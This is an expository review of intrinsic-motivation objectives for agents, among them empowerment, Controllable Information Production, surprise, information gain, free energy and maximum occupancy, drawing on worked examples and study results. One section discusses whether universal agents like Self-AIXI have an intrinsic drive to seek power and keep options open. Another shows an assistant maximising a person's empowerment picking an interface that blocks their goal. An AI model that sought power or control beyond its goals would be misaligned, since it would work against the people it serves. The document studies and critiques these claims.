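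A hanging pendulum swings back towards rest after a small push, but when it is upright, the slightest push determines which way it falls. Tiomkin and colleagues simulated a pendulum with a weak motor, whose controller looked half a second ahead and always moved towards higher empowerment. The controller swung the pendulum back and forth for about 13 seconds until it stood upright, then held it there with very small forces, even though the objective did not include height. The same rule balanced a pole on a cart and a double pendulum with a motor only at its middle joint.

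### Controllable Information Production

In *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, Shah and Tiomkin (2026), one of whom led the pendulum study, propose dropping the channel. They argue that objectives based on mutual information require a designer to choose the variables, and that this choice biases the agent's behavior. They also consider mutual information at best a proxy for properties of the dynamics such as stability and chaos.

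Controllable Information Production (CIP) is the sum of the system's positive Lyapunov exponents along the agent's path, calculated as if its commands did not react to disturbances. If disturbances grow at 2 per second in one direction and shrink at 3 per second in another, CIP is 2 nats per second, or about 2.9 bits per second. It counts as information production because growing disturbances make it possible to tell apart states that once looked identical. Shah and Tiomkin derive CIP from optimal control theory and prove that under the best feedback, the remaining rate of growth is at most CIP.

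The formula includes how disturbances to the state grow, but not how strongly the agent's actions affect the state. An unstable position that the agent cannot hold could therefore score as highly as one it can hold. Control matters only indirectly, because an agent that cannot steady itself soon falls out of the position.

Shah and Tiomkin compared CIP with six other objectives on three pendulum systems and a two-dimensional humanoid hanging by its feet. The table gives the average height of the tip or head near the end of the run, where 0 is hanging and 1 is fully upright. The last column gives the best result among five methods, including DIAYN, that reward distinguishable skills, varied states or prediction errors.

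| System | CIP | Empowerment | Best of the other five |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pole on a cart | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Double pendulum | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Triple pendulum | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Flat humanoid | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

CIP clearly did best at standing things up, but the comparison favoured it in some ways. CIP and empowerment had access to the true dynamics, whereas DIAYN and three of the other methods had to learn from interaction, using default settings. CIP also used a planner that compared many possible command sequences, while the empowerment agent did not. The planner cannot explain CIP's whole advantage, because a method that rewarded varied states used the same planner and never averaged above 0.55, but the gap between CIP and empowerment reflects both the objective and the planner. Empowerment had balanced a double pendulum in the earlier study, although the motor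 was at the middle joint there and at the base here.

Height is also a favourable test for CIP, since a pendulum is most unstable when upright. In a box with energy-absorbing walls, a CIP agent stayed away from the walls and explored less of the box than an agent that moved at random. The designer still has to decide what belongs in the system's state, and the current method needs a simulator that can supply the derivatives of the dynamics.

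### Horizon and sensors

The objection to designer-chosen variables applies to empowerment even on a grid. Klyubin and colleagues placed a box on a grid and calculated five-step empowerment around it. When the agent was more than five cells from the box, the box made no difference, and empowerment was log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. Empowerment fell to as low as 5.86 bits near a box that would not move, because the box blocked some paths. It rose to as much as 7.79 bits near a box the agent could push, because the agent could now control the box's position as well as its own. But when the sensor left out the pushable box's position, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, so an agent without that sensor would have no reason to approach the box.

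A short horizon can also miss control that comes from combining actions. Belikov describes a device with a display that shows 0 after the first of two button presses and shows whether the two presses differed after the second. If both presses are random, neither alone carries information about the next display, but together they determine the final display and carry 1 bit. Adding up one-step scores would miss this bit.

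Defenders can reply that a measure of control should depend on what an agent can do and perceive, because control itself does. That seems right for comparing bodies and sensors, but it lets a designer strongly influence behaviour by choosing which variables to include. When Ji and colleagues defined empowerment over all the variables of the ant-like robot and a ball, the robot went to the centre of the arena. When they included only the ball's position, the robot went to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions. In Crafter, they included only the agent's inventory, because they did not want to reward the agent for precise control over its hunger and health, which could include learning to make itself less healthy.

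Objects with many settings create a related problem. Belikov warns that an agent could spend all its time flipping a switch with many positions. He suggests giving agents limited energy and motors that become unreliable as the energy runs out. Empowerment would then fall whenever the agent stayed at the switch too long, which would give the agent a reason to recharge. He has proposed this as an experiment but has not yet reported results.

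### The need for a model

An agent cannot calculate its empowerment without some idea of what its actions do. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes between objective empowerment, calculated from the true dynamics, and subjective empowerment, calculated from the agent's beliefs. Subjective empowerment is too high if the agent wrongly believes that a lever opens a door, and too low if the agent has never discovered a lever that works.

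Empowerment gives the agent little incentive to correct such mistakes. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) say that empowerment is not designed for exploration, and that an agent with high empowerment has no reason to learn more about its environment. They present it as a complement to curiosity. The agent also doesn't always need a complete model, because empowerment depends only on the dynamics within the horizon. Ji and colleagues estimated it from experience without first learning a model of the game.

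Memory becomes useful when the sensors do not reveal the whole state. For example, two buttons might turn a lamp on and off but swap functions depending on a hidden mode, with both modes equally likely. An agent that does not know the mode has 0 bits of control over the lamp, and one that has worked it out from earlier presses has 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues show in *Keep Your Options Open* that taking such context into account never lowers average empowerment. This gives M a role that the empty shell lacks, because the agent needs an internal record of its situation to use all the control its body allows.

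### Other agents' control

Other agents can reduce an agent's empowerment by making its surroundings less predictable. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends the Gaussian calculation to groups by treating other agents' actions as noise. For example, an agent whose signal is three times as strong as the background noise has a capacity of ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. If another agent's movements triple the noise, the capacity falls to ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. The method adjusts each agent's distribution of actions in turn until no agent can gain by changing its own.

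When two agents joined by a tendon each maximised their own empowerment, they cooperated if their strengths were similar, but the stronger came to dominate if they differed. A simulated flock of 125 agents, which would normally settle on a common heading, split into two bands moving in opposite directions. Shah and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which agents that maximised the number of different views they could reach formed a cohesive, aligned flock. What the agents sense therefore influences whether a group holds together.

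One response is to have an agent maximise someone else's empowerment instead of its own, as an artificial assistant might do for a person. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example of how this could go wrong. A person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it, and the assistant can offer one of two interfaces. The first blocks all four goals but provides seven switches. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8³ = 512 possible histories and an empowerment of 9 bits. The second freezes the switches but lets the person reach any goal. The person can reach one of the four goals at one of three times, or reach none, which makes 13 histories and an empowerment of 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the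 first interface, although only the second lets the person reach their goal.

The mismatch also occurs without useless switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal. They compared empowerment with how much the outcome revealed about the person's goal, which can never exceed empowerment. The same state scored highest on both measures in only 58% of the environments.

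### Does a universal agent maximise empowerment?

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises reward. It considers every computable environment, weights each one by its prior probability and how well it fits past experience, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly. A variant called Self-AIXI replaces the exhaustive planning with predictions of its own behaviour, which it makes using a weighted mixture of policies. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that Self-AIXI in effect maximises empowerment as it learns.

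Their argument, which is purely theoretical, rearranges the variational bound into

variational empowerment = empowerment − Σ D(π*‖ζ),

where π* is the policy that earns the most reward, and the sum runs over the steps up to the horizon. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π* and the divergence shrinks to zero, which raises the left-hand side. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that universal agents may seek power for two reasons: because it helps them gain reward, and because they have an intrinsic drive to keep their options open.

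The conclusion does not follow, because the divergence is only the gap between the bound and the true value. Closing that gap makes the estimate more accurate but gives the agent no more control. Suppose the most rewarding policy is to enter and stay in a sealed room where no action has any effect. Self-AIXI could learn to predict this behaviour perfectly. The divergence would then be zero, but so would the agent's empowerment in the room.

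The formula also relies on a questionable substitution. In the variational bound, q estimates the probability of the agent's actions given their results. Hayashi and Takahashi replace it with ζ, which predicts actions before their results are known. They also replace the true probabilities, which q approximates, with π*, a policy for earning reward. Such a policy may generate very little information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that an agent pursuing a known goal by a deterministic policy generates no directed information from actions to outcomes, because its actions involve no chance. The divergence term is also not essential to Self-AIXI, since Hayashi and Takahashi give it an adjustable weight, and setting that weight to zero restores the original agent.

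If a designer adds a genuine empowerment bonus to an agent's reward, the agent will prefer the region with more control whenever two regions are otherwise equally rewarding. The behaviour of the Crafter agents, which gathered resources and killed enemies, and of the stronger of the two agents on the tendon suggests that this preference can resemble a search for power. The interface with seven switches suggests that it can also lead to control that serves no goal. None of these examples shows that an agent maximising only reward also has a drive for empowerment. The usual argument that such an agent would seek power rests on control being useful for many goals, not on the equation for Self-AIXI.

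## Surprise, information gain and free energy

An agent that maximises empowerment has little reason to correct its mistakes about the world. Objectives that refer to the agent's own predictions or beliefs do not necessarily solve this problem, because they can favour opposite behaviours. An agent with a surprise reward seeks readings it did not predict, and one with an information-gain reward seeks readings that change its beliefs. An agent that minimises free energy avoids surprising readings, although it may accept some if it will learn from them.

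### Surprise and the noisy display

After a history h of actions and readings, the agent assigns probability q(s′|h,a) to the next reading s′ if it takes action a. The surprise reward is −log₂ q(s′|h,a), so a reading given a 50% chance earns 1 bit, and one given a 10% chance earns about 3.3 bits. According to *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), early formal versions of curiosity rewarded surprising observations, using the errors of a prediction model the agent was still learning. Large errors can show where the agent has something left to learn.

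But errors also come from chance. Suppose a display shows one of four pictures at random at every step, and the agent already knows the odds. A drawer next to it contains either a red card or a blue one, with equal probability. The display yields 2 bits of surprise at every step, while opening the drawer yields 1 bit, once. Over ten steps, an agent that only watches the display gets 20 bits and one that takes a step to open the drawer gets 19, so an agent that maximises surprise will never open the drawer.

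Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes it to a confusion between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance and shrinks with more data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and does not. The television may already be on, or the agent may hold a remote control and switch it on itself. If W stands for everything the agent doesn't know about how the world works, its expected surprise is the sum of the two:

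H(S′|h,a) = I(W;S′|h,a) + H(S′|W,h,a).

The first term is what the agent expects to learn from the reading, and the second is the noise that would remain even if the agent knew W. The terms are 1 bit and 0 bits for the drawer, and 0 bits and 2 bits for the display.

An information-gain reward counts only the first term. After each reading, the reward is the divergence of the agent's new beliefs about W from its old ones, and its average is I(W;S′|h,a). An agent with this reward opens the drawer and ignores the display.

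A random source can hold an agent's attention for a while if the agent doesn't know the odds. Suppose the screen shows coin tosses, and the agent starts out thinking every possible bias of the coin is equally likely. The first toss gives it about 0.28 bits about the bias, but the hundredth gives less than 0.01. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* nevertheless lists the noisy TV as a paradox for information gain, because a viewer who does not know that the screen is random might keep looking for hidden messages. That seems right for an agent that estimates its information gain badly, but one that updates its beliefs correctly and counts pure noise among its hypotheses should lose interest.

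Exact beliefs about W are rarely available, so many systems reward learning progress, the rate at which prediction errors fall. Jürgen Schmidhuber's related objective, compression progress, rewards the agent when an improved model shortens its description of its history. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests a reward for improved prediction in a 30 × 30 grid where half the cells produce fresh noise. The agent starts at the edge of the noisy half, but the main measure of success is how well its model predicts the other 450 cells.

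### Variational free energy

Minimising free energy reverses the sign of surprise. On this theory, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, an organism perceives and acts so that its sensations stay probable under its own model of how they arise. Calculating that probability exactly means adding up every hidden state of the environment that could have produced the reading, which is usually impractical. The organism therefore holds an approximate belief Q(e) about the hidden state and minimises the variational free energy,

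F = D(Q(e)‖p(e|s)) − log₂ p(s).

The divergence is never negative, so F is an upper bound on the surprise −log₂ p(s). The same quantity can also be written as

F = D(Q(e)‖p(e)) − Σₑ Q(e) log₂ p(s|e),

which requires only the agent's prior beliefs and its model of the sensors. The first term, known as complexity, penalises moving away from the prior. The sum is the accuracy, which is high when the belief explains the reading well.

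Suppose an agent thinks a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, and a glance at the door is right 90% of the time. The agent glances, and the door looks locked. Under the agent's model, this reading had a probability of one half, so the surprise is 1 bit. If the agent ignores the glance and keeps its old belief, the free energy F is 1.74 bits. If it raises its probability that the door is locked to 90%, F falls to 1 bit (0.53 bits of complexity and 0.47 bits of inaccuracy), the lowest value any belief can achieve. To reduce the surprise itself, the agent has to act so that it gets different readings.

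### Expected free energy

An agent choosing what to do next needs a version of F for readings it has not yet had. In active inference, the approach to planning based on this theory, the agent scores each policy π by its expected free energy,

G(π) = average of [log₂ q(e|π) − log₂ p̃(e,s)],

and prefers policies with low scores. Here q is what the agent predicts will happen under the policy, and p̃ is its model of the world altered so that the readings it prefers are the probable ones. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) goes through the next step, which is to split p̃(e,s) into p(e|s) and p̃(s). If p(e|s) is what the agent would believe after each reading, the result is

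G(π) = −I(E;S|π) − Σₛ q(s|π) log₂ p̃(s).

The mutual information in the first term is the information gain, or epistemic value. It measures how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state from the readings. The second term penalizes readings the agent does not prefer, and its negative is the policy's pragmatic value.

Suppose a hungry animal can either eat from a known supply or look to see whether more food lies to the left or to the right, which it thinks equally likely. Its possible readings are "fed", "left" and "right". With strong preferences of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, eating has a G of 0.32 bits. Looking gains 1 bit of information, but either reading it can produce has a surprise of 3.32 bits under these preferences, so its G is 2.32 bits and the animal eats. With weaker preferences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, eating has a G of 1.32 bits and looking has a G of 0.74 bits, so the animal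 looks first.

If all readings are equally preferred, the second term is the same for every policy, so the agent maximises information gain. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) proves this, but adds that an agent with approximate beliefs maximises only its estimate of the gain. If the agent prefers some readings to others, it trades off information gain against getting the readings it prefers.

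Expected free energy also splits into risk, the divergence of the predicted readings from the preferred ones, and ambiguity, the average noise in the readings given the hidden state:

G(π) = D(q(s|π)‖p̃(s)) + Σₑ q(e|π) H(S|e).

The information gain is still present, but split between the two terms, and it can stop affecting behaviour. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) covers systems with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, where the information gain can be the same whatever the agent does. For example, a robot can't see better by moving if its position sensor is equally noisy everywhere, but it has a reason to move towards a lamp if the sensor works better there.

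Critics of the free energy principle often object that an agent that avoids surprise could shut itself in a dark room with food, water and shelter and have no incentive to leave. The information-gain term gives the agent an incentive only if there is something outside that it doesn't know and could find out, and if its preferences are weak enough not to outweigh the information gain. Those preferences assign values to particular observations in advance, much as an extrinsic reward does, so active inference is only partly an intrinsic objective.

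### Maximum occupancy

The maximum occupancy principle needs neither beliefs nor preferences. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that an agent should make its future paths of actions and states as varied as possible. It chooses its policy to maximise

V = average of Σₜ γᵗ [α H(A|eₜ) + β H(E′|eₜ,aₜ)],

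where γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later steps. The first entropy measures how varied the agent's own choices are in each state, and the second how unpredictable the world's response is. The researchers show that entropy is the only suitable measure if rarer paths must count for more, the measure must vary smoothly, and the occupancy of a path must be the sum of the occupancies of its parts.

An agent that maximises this objective will usually try to stay alive, even though the objective has no term for survival. Suppose β is 0, γ is 0.9 and a living agent always has four actions available. Choosing among them at random for ever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 bits. A dead agent can only stay where it is, which is worth nothing. If the agent will starve in five steps unless it walks straight to some food, moving at random until it dies yields 8.2 bits. Walking straight to the food yields nothing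 for five steps but then leads to 20 bits, worth 11.8 after discounting, so the agent goes to the food.

In one simulation, a mouse shared a grid with a cat and a single source of food. The mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded, and it circled clockwise and counterclockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded only for being alive did the same, but up to 90% of its circuits were clockwise. When the researchers applied the principle to a pole on a cart, the cart kept the pole swinging from side to side instead of balancing it upright.

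A positive β makes randomness in the world attractive. In a four-room grid, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one room noisy, so that an agent inside it moved at random whatever it did. Agents spent more time there as β increased. They spent less time there as γ increased, because an agent that looks far enough ahead needs to reach food reliably. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* describes the corresponding paradox, in which a gambler finds a roulette wheel with a myriad of possible bets and never leaves.

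Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also found that agents minimising expected free energy behaved much less variably, and proved that the best policy for such an agent in their setting is deterministic. But Kiefer (2025) points out in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that those agents could see the whole state of their world. They had nothing to find out, so the part of active inference that deals with uncertainty had no effect.

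Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, later compared agents in an environment they could only partly observe. The agents lived on a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Food came and went at random, and an agent could tell whether a source was full only by standing on it. The active inference agent had a lower preference for running out of energy and equal preferences for all other states. It settled beside one source and survived for a long time. The empowerment agent, which looked five steps ahead, also stayed near one source, since the other was eight steps away. The maximum occupancy agent kept travelling between the two.

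Adding randomness to the active inference agent's choices made it roam more, but it also died sooner. When its choices were about as random as the maximum occupancy agent's and it survived about as long, it travelled between the sources 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the maximum occupancy agent. Random choices alone therefore do not explain the difference. The active inference agent had two reasons to stay at the food source, which provided food and was also the only place where it could learn anything. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect it to roam more widely in an environment with things to learn in more places. The maximum occupancy principle also maximises something close to variety of movement, so the test shows a difference between the objectives more clearly than it shows which is better.

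### Constrained entropy maximisation

Kiefer argues that empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy are all versions of one principle: make some distribution as spread out as possible, subject to a constraint. For empowerment, the mutual information between actions and later readings is H(S′) − H(S′|A), so the readings should be varied, but the actions should determine them. For active inference, expected free energy can be written as

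G(π) = average of [−log₂ p̃(e,s)] − H(E|π).

Minimising it spreads future states as widely as possible while keeping states and readings probable under the agent's model, which includes its preferences.

Kiefer finds that maximum occupancy has a hidden constraint, because the model assumes that the agent continues to exist as something distinct from its environment. In the simulations, death is a state with one action and no entropy. In reality, a dead organism decays into its surroundings and the total entropy rises, so an agent that maximised the entropy of the whole system should favour death. The principle favours survival only because the modeller has already separated the agent's actions from the states of the world. This objection is strongest when β is positive. When β is 0, the default in the experiments, only the agent's own choices count, so its decay would add nothing, but the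 model still needs the separation.

The unification leaves out most of what determines an agent's behaviour, because every mutual information, including predictive information, fits the same pattern. Behaviour depends on which entropies the objective rewards and which it penalises. Giving β a negative value turns maximum occupancy into an approximation of empowerment, but it also makes the agent avoid the noisy room instead of being drawn to it. Kiefer accepts that a negative β departs from the spirit of the principle, and that adding preferences to empowerment can change behaviour significantly.

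The choice of variables matters just as much. Without preferences, minimising expected free energy maximises the information that readings carry about the hidden state, not the information that actions carry about readings. When the agent opens the drawer that holds the card, it learns 1 bit about the world but gains no control over the card's colour. A lamp switch that it already understands gives it 1 bit of control but no new information. Kiefer still treats the two quantities as closely related because an agent's actions influence which states it reaches.

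Kiefer also derives a more direct link between empowerment and free energy, but the derivation contains an error. Kiefer writes the mutual information between policies and readings as H(π) − H(S|π) instead of H(S) − H(S|π). If four equally likely policies all lead to the same reading, Kiefer's expression gives 2 bits, even though the agent has no influence on the reading.

Nedergaard and Morales Araya (2026), in *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity*, unify a different set of objectives. They require that an intrinsic reward not depend on how the agent's information is represented, and conclude that it must depend on how rarely the agent visits a state. Their rewards form a family with a single parameter. One value gives a count-based bonus, which shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, and another gives maximum entropy exploration, which favours visiting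 all states equally often. However, an agent can visit many rare states while learning little about the world, or the reverse.

### The alarm environment

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, by Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, uses an imaginary machine to separate the two. The machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never rings. On the first step, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes, inspection or play. In inspection mode, the agent is told whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off. In play mode, the agent isn't told, but the display keeps running. The agent's buttons control a digit on the display, while a fair coin decides the colour. The agent knows from the start how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from it. In both modes, the agent can observe the alarm if it rings.

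The researchers compare policies by whether one agent's history can be used to reproduce another's. Suppose someone has a record of everything the first agent did and observed, but does not know which possible world it came from. The first agent's history can reproduce the second's if this person can turn the record into a history the second agent might have had, with the right probabilities in every possible world. They may use random numbers and let the first agent run for longer. If the first agent's history can reproduce the second's to any desired accuracy, but not the other way round, the first agent has explored strictly better.

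Someone with an inspecting agent's history can use it to simulate a playing agent's history by following the playing agent's rule for pressing buttons, generating the display from its known odds and copying the alarm record. The reverse is impossible because a playing agent's history doesn't determine what an inspection would find. After a thousand silent steps, the alarm might be due at step 2,000 or might never ring. The playing agent's record is the same in both cases, so any method of guessing must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Waiting longer doesn't help, since the alarm could be set for later still. If a policy inspects with probability s, the unavoidable error is (1 − s)/2.

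Several familiar rewards nevertheless favour play:

- **Counts.** A count-based bonus pays more for readings the agent has seldom seen. After inspection nearly every reading is a zero, while play keeps producing other readings. Over 64 steps, an agent in play mode can earn about 23 units, compared with at most 17 after inspection. Every policy that maximises the bonus over 64 or more steps skips inspection.
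- **Surprise.** The first reading carries 2 bits of surprise in either mode. After that, the coin that sets the display's colour provides 1 bit every time the display changes, while a display that is off provides none. Play therefore wins at every discount rate.
- **Empowerment.** In play mode the agent controls the digit, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment whenever the display is active. After inspection it has none.

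Maximum occupancy scores visible states, so Viteri and colleagues test it in a simpler world. One action, READ, reveals an unknown bit, and the other, NOISE, leads to one of two states at random. With α = β = 1, the best policy chooses READ with probability one third, because READ leads to one outcome and NOISE to two, and entropy is highest when all three are equally likely. Maximum entropy exploration does worse in a similar example, where every optimal policy chooses an uninformative random state and stays there.

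### When belief updates mislead

In the alarm example, rewards for changes in belief avoid these mistakes and favour inspection at every discount rate. But they can cause other problems, depending on how they measure the change. In another of the paper's examples, four fair bits describe the world. One action reveals all four at once, while the other reveals only the first three, one at a time. The table gives the total undiscounted reward under four measures of how much the agent's beliefs change at each update.

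| Measure of each update | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---:|---:|
| Information gain | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Squared change (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Squared change in square roots (Hellinger) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The last two measures favour the action that reveals less. The absolute change in a set of probabilities can never exceed 2, however much the agent learns in one step, but each halving of the possibilities scores 1. An agent can therefore score more by learning in small steps. Information gain avoids this flaw because its expected values add up to the total reduction in uncertainty, whatever steps the agent takes.

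Compression progress has a different weakness. Suppose one button reveals an unknown bit about the world and another gives the result of a single coin toss. Every later reading repeats the first. Either way, the history is one random bit repeated, so a compressor without information about which button is which has no basis for scoring the informative one higher. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any such compressor, fixed in advance, a policy that presses the useless button can earn the highest possible score under at least one of the two ways of wiring the buttons. The proof does not apply if the compressor is given the wiring.

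### When information gain rewards better exploration

Even information gain can fail to distinguish inspection from play. Viteri and colleagues give the agent a prior probability of one half that the alarm never rings, a quarter that it rings at the first opportunity, an eighth at the second, and so on. This prior has an entropy of 2 bits. Inspection provides 1 bit immediately, but an agent in play mode also grows steadily more certain that the alarm will never ring as the silence continues. Over an unlimited run without discounting, every policy gains exactly 2 bits in total. On average the playing agent's uncertainty disappears, although there is always some possible world in which its record is no better than a coin toss for predicting whether the alarm will ring.

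How serious this is depends on whether average or worst-case errors matter more. Someone who trusts the prior could reply that the troublesome worlds become improbable enough to ignore. The researchers' criterion requires accuracy in every possible world, including the improbable ones.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which the two standards agree. If there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and readings, and the agent's prior gives every world nonzero probability, then a policy that explores strictly better than another has a strictly higher expected total information gain, without discounting. The same is true of the squared-change reward.

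The proof relies on there being a least probable world. If that world has prior probability 1/16, a reconstruction with an average error of 1% can have an error of at most 16% in any one world. So as the average error goes to zero, the error in every world does too. The proof doesn't apply to the alarm example, which has no least probable world because each later ringing time is half as probable as the one before.

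The result extends to infinite sets of worlds if every world has positive probability, the prior's entropy is finite and the set is compact. Roughly, compactness means that a sequence of possible worlds cannot approach a kind of behaviour that no possible world has. The alarm example violates this condition. As the ringing time gets later, the worlds approach one in which inspection indicates that the alarm will ring but it never does, and that world is not in the set.

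Discounting can also undo the guarantee. Suppose one action reveals three of four unknown bits immediately and another reveals all four a step later. If each step of delay halves the reward, the first action earns 3 bits and the second earns 2, although the second leaves the agent knowing more. In the alarm example, discounting helps because it favours inspection, which gives an immediate answer.

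The theorem also does not guarantee that an agent can learn everything. If the agent must choose one of two unknown bits to read with its first action, and the other is then permanently lost, no policy explores strictly better than any other.

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement for any set of possible worlds. The score is a weighted sum of the errors that remain when an agent's history is used to reproduce each of a long list of alternative experiments. They prove that no algorithm can calculate such a score for every computable policy. In a small study with 22 sets of four or eight worlds, they chose three-step policies that minimised the average reconstruction error and compared them with policies chosen for the squared-change reward. On the four-step experiment that was hardest to reproduce, the new policies had smaller errors in 18 sets,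 tied in two and did worse in two.

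## What these objectives make an agent encode about its environment

Viteri and colleagues judge exploration by an agent's complete history of actions and readings. The agent keeps only what its internal state M can hold, so it may explore thoroughly and retain very little. To find out what an objective makes an agent encode, an observer therefore has to examine M.

### What memory adds to the senses

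The mutual information I(E;M) between the environment and the internal state is too generous a measure. A camera would score highly on it, although its memory only copies what its sensor shows. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, count only the information that the internal state carries about the environment beyond what the current readings carry. They call this quantity representation:

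R = I(E;M|S).

The camera's R is 0 because its current reading determines its memory. *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems* (Schossau, Adami and Hintze, 2018) describes R as "what a brain knows about its world with its eyes closed".

The drawer was equally likely to hold a red card or a blue one. While it is open, the sensor shows the colour and R is 0. Once it shuts, the reading is the same for either card, and an agent that remembers the colour has an R of 1 bit. If its memory is wrong 10% of the time, R is about 0.53 bits. If someone then replaces the card with a randomly chosen one, R falls to 0 although the memory is unchanged, and the agent is now wrong about the card half the time. Marstaller and colleagues accept that internal states can misrepresent the world in this way, and treat this possibility of error as a difference between representations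 and sensor readings.

The phrase about closed eyes is slightly misleading. Suppose an agent remembers whether a door was locked an hour ago, and its sensor shows only whether someone has turned the key since. If all possibilities are equally likely, neither the memory nor the reading alone gives any information about the door's present state, but together they determine it. I(E;M) is then 0, so the agent would know nothing about the door with its eyes closed, yet R is 1 bit.

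### Evolved animats

Marstaller and colleagues measured R in animats, simulated creatures with sensors, motors and a small network as a brain. Each animat moves along the bottom row of a 20 × 20 grid and has to catch small blocks, two cells wide, and avoid large ones, four cells wide. The blocks fall diagonally to the left or right for 20 steps. The animat has four upward-looking sensors with a blind spot in the middle, and only three of the eight possible sensor patterns identify the block's size. It therefore has to compare sensor readings from at least two time steps to tell what is falling and where it will land.

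The researchers evolved two kinds of brain, neural networks and Markov brains, each with four sensor nodes, ten internal nodes and two motor nodes. The neural networks pass weighted sums through a tanh function. In Markov brains, each node is on or off and logic gates connect the nodes. In every generation, the program tested 100 brains on all 80 starting conditions, gave the more successful ones more offspring and mutated the copies. Mutations could change both the wiring and the calculations. Each run lasted 10,000 generations, and the researchers did 200 runs for each kind of brain. Fitness depended only on catching and avoiding blocks, so any rise in R was a by-product.

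To calculate R, the researchers described the environment by four yes-or-no features: whether any sensor was active, which side the block was on, how big it was and which way it was moving. They acknowledge that this choice reflects their own view of what matters and leaves out some of what an animat could discover.

Average R rose in both kinds of brain but rose further in the Markov brains, which also performed better. Eighteen of the 200 Markov brain runs produced a perfect player, while the best neural network made 77 correct decisions out of 80. At the end of the runs, fitness and R had a rank correlation of 0.55 across the Markov brains. Across the neural networks the correlation was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero, even though R and fitness had both risen over the generations. In an earlier experiment with neural networks with fixed wiring, R stayed roughly constant as fitness improved.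 R is therefore not a general measure of competence. Marstaller and colleagues suspect that tanh nodes make it harder for a network to form memories.

Better evidence that the Markov brains used what they stored comes from I(S;A′), the information that the latest reading gave about the next action. It rose at first and then fell, while the entropy of the actions stayed fairly constant, so something other than the latest reading was increasingly driving the motors. Because sensor nodes cannot store anything, even a delayed response to an old reading had to pass through the internal states. The researchers call I(S;A′) predictive information, but it links readings to actions, not to later readings, and rewarding it would have favoured reactive animats.

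Both kinds of brain carried more information about the environment one step earlier than about its present state. The amount peaked at two steps back and was lower at three. Marstaller and colleagues attribute the peak to the time it takes to work out which way a block is moving. The brains also spread most features over several nodes, which together could carry more information about a feature than they carried separately.

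Schossau and colleagues point out that an agent with a high R might represent an approaching threat and do nothing about it, while an agent that only reacts to its sensors might do well without any representation. They later tried selecting for R directly, partly because R and performance can vary independently.

### Two routes to encoding

The animats evolved memory because their task required it. An intrinsic objective can make an agent encode its environment in two ways. It can give a higher score when the agent's internal states track the environment. It can also use a score that does not depend on internal states, but that the agent cannot calculate without learning how the environment behaves.

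| Objective | Part played by internal states in the score | What the agent needs in order to calculate it | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step predictive information | None | The odds of each next reading | Model |
| Empowerment | None | The odds of later readings after each action sequence | Model |
| Information gain | Changes in belief | Beliefs and a way of updating them | Both |
| Free energy | The present belief | A prior and a model of how hidden states cause readings | Both |

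The robots that maximised predictive information had limited models. The tables in the wheeled robots of Zahedi, Ay and Der held information about the arena only to the extent that the arena affected the wheel speeds. The objective would belong to the reward route if the score were the information that M gives about future readings, because the agent could then raise its score by remembering more.

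Empowerment requires a model only of what the agent's actions affect within its horizon. An agent that uses Mohamed and Rezende's method learns to recognise its actions from their results, so it can ignore anything its actions leave unchanged, such as the weather. Empowerment can also reward memory indirectly, as with the lamp whose buttons depend on a hidden mode. But a designer can supply the model instead. In Shah and Tiomkin's pendulum tests, the empowerment agent had access to the true dynamics, so it did not need to learn them. The model route therefore depends on how engineers build the agent as well as on the objective.

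An agent rewarded for information gain earns 1 bit by opening the drawer. If it retains its new belief after the drawer shuts, its R is also 1 bit. But the agent earns the reward only when its belief changes, so if its memory faded, it could earn the same bit again by reopening the drawer.

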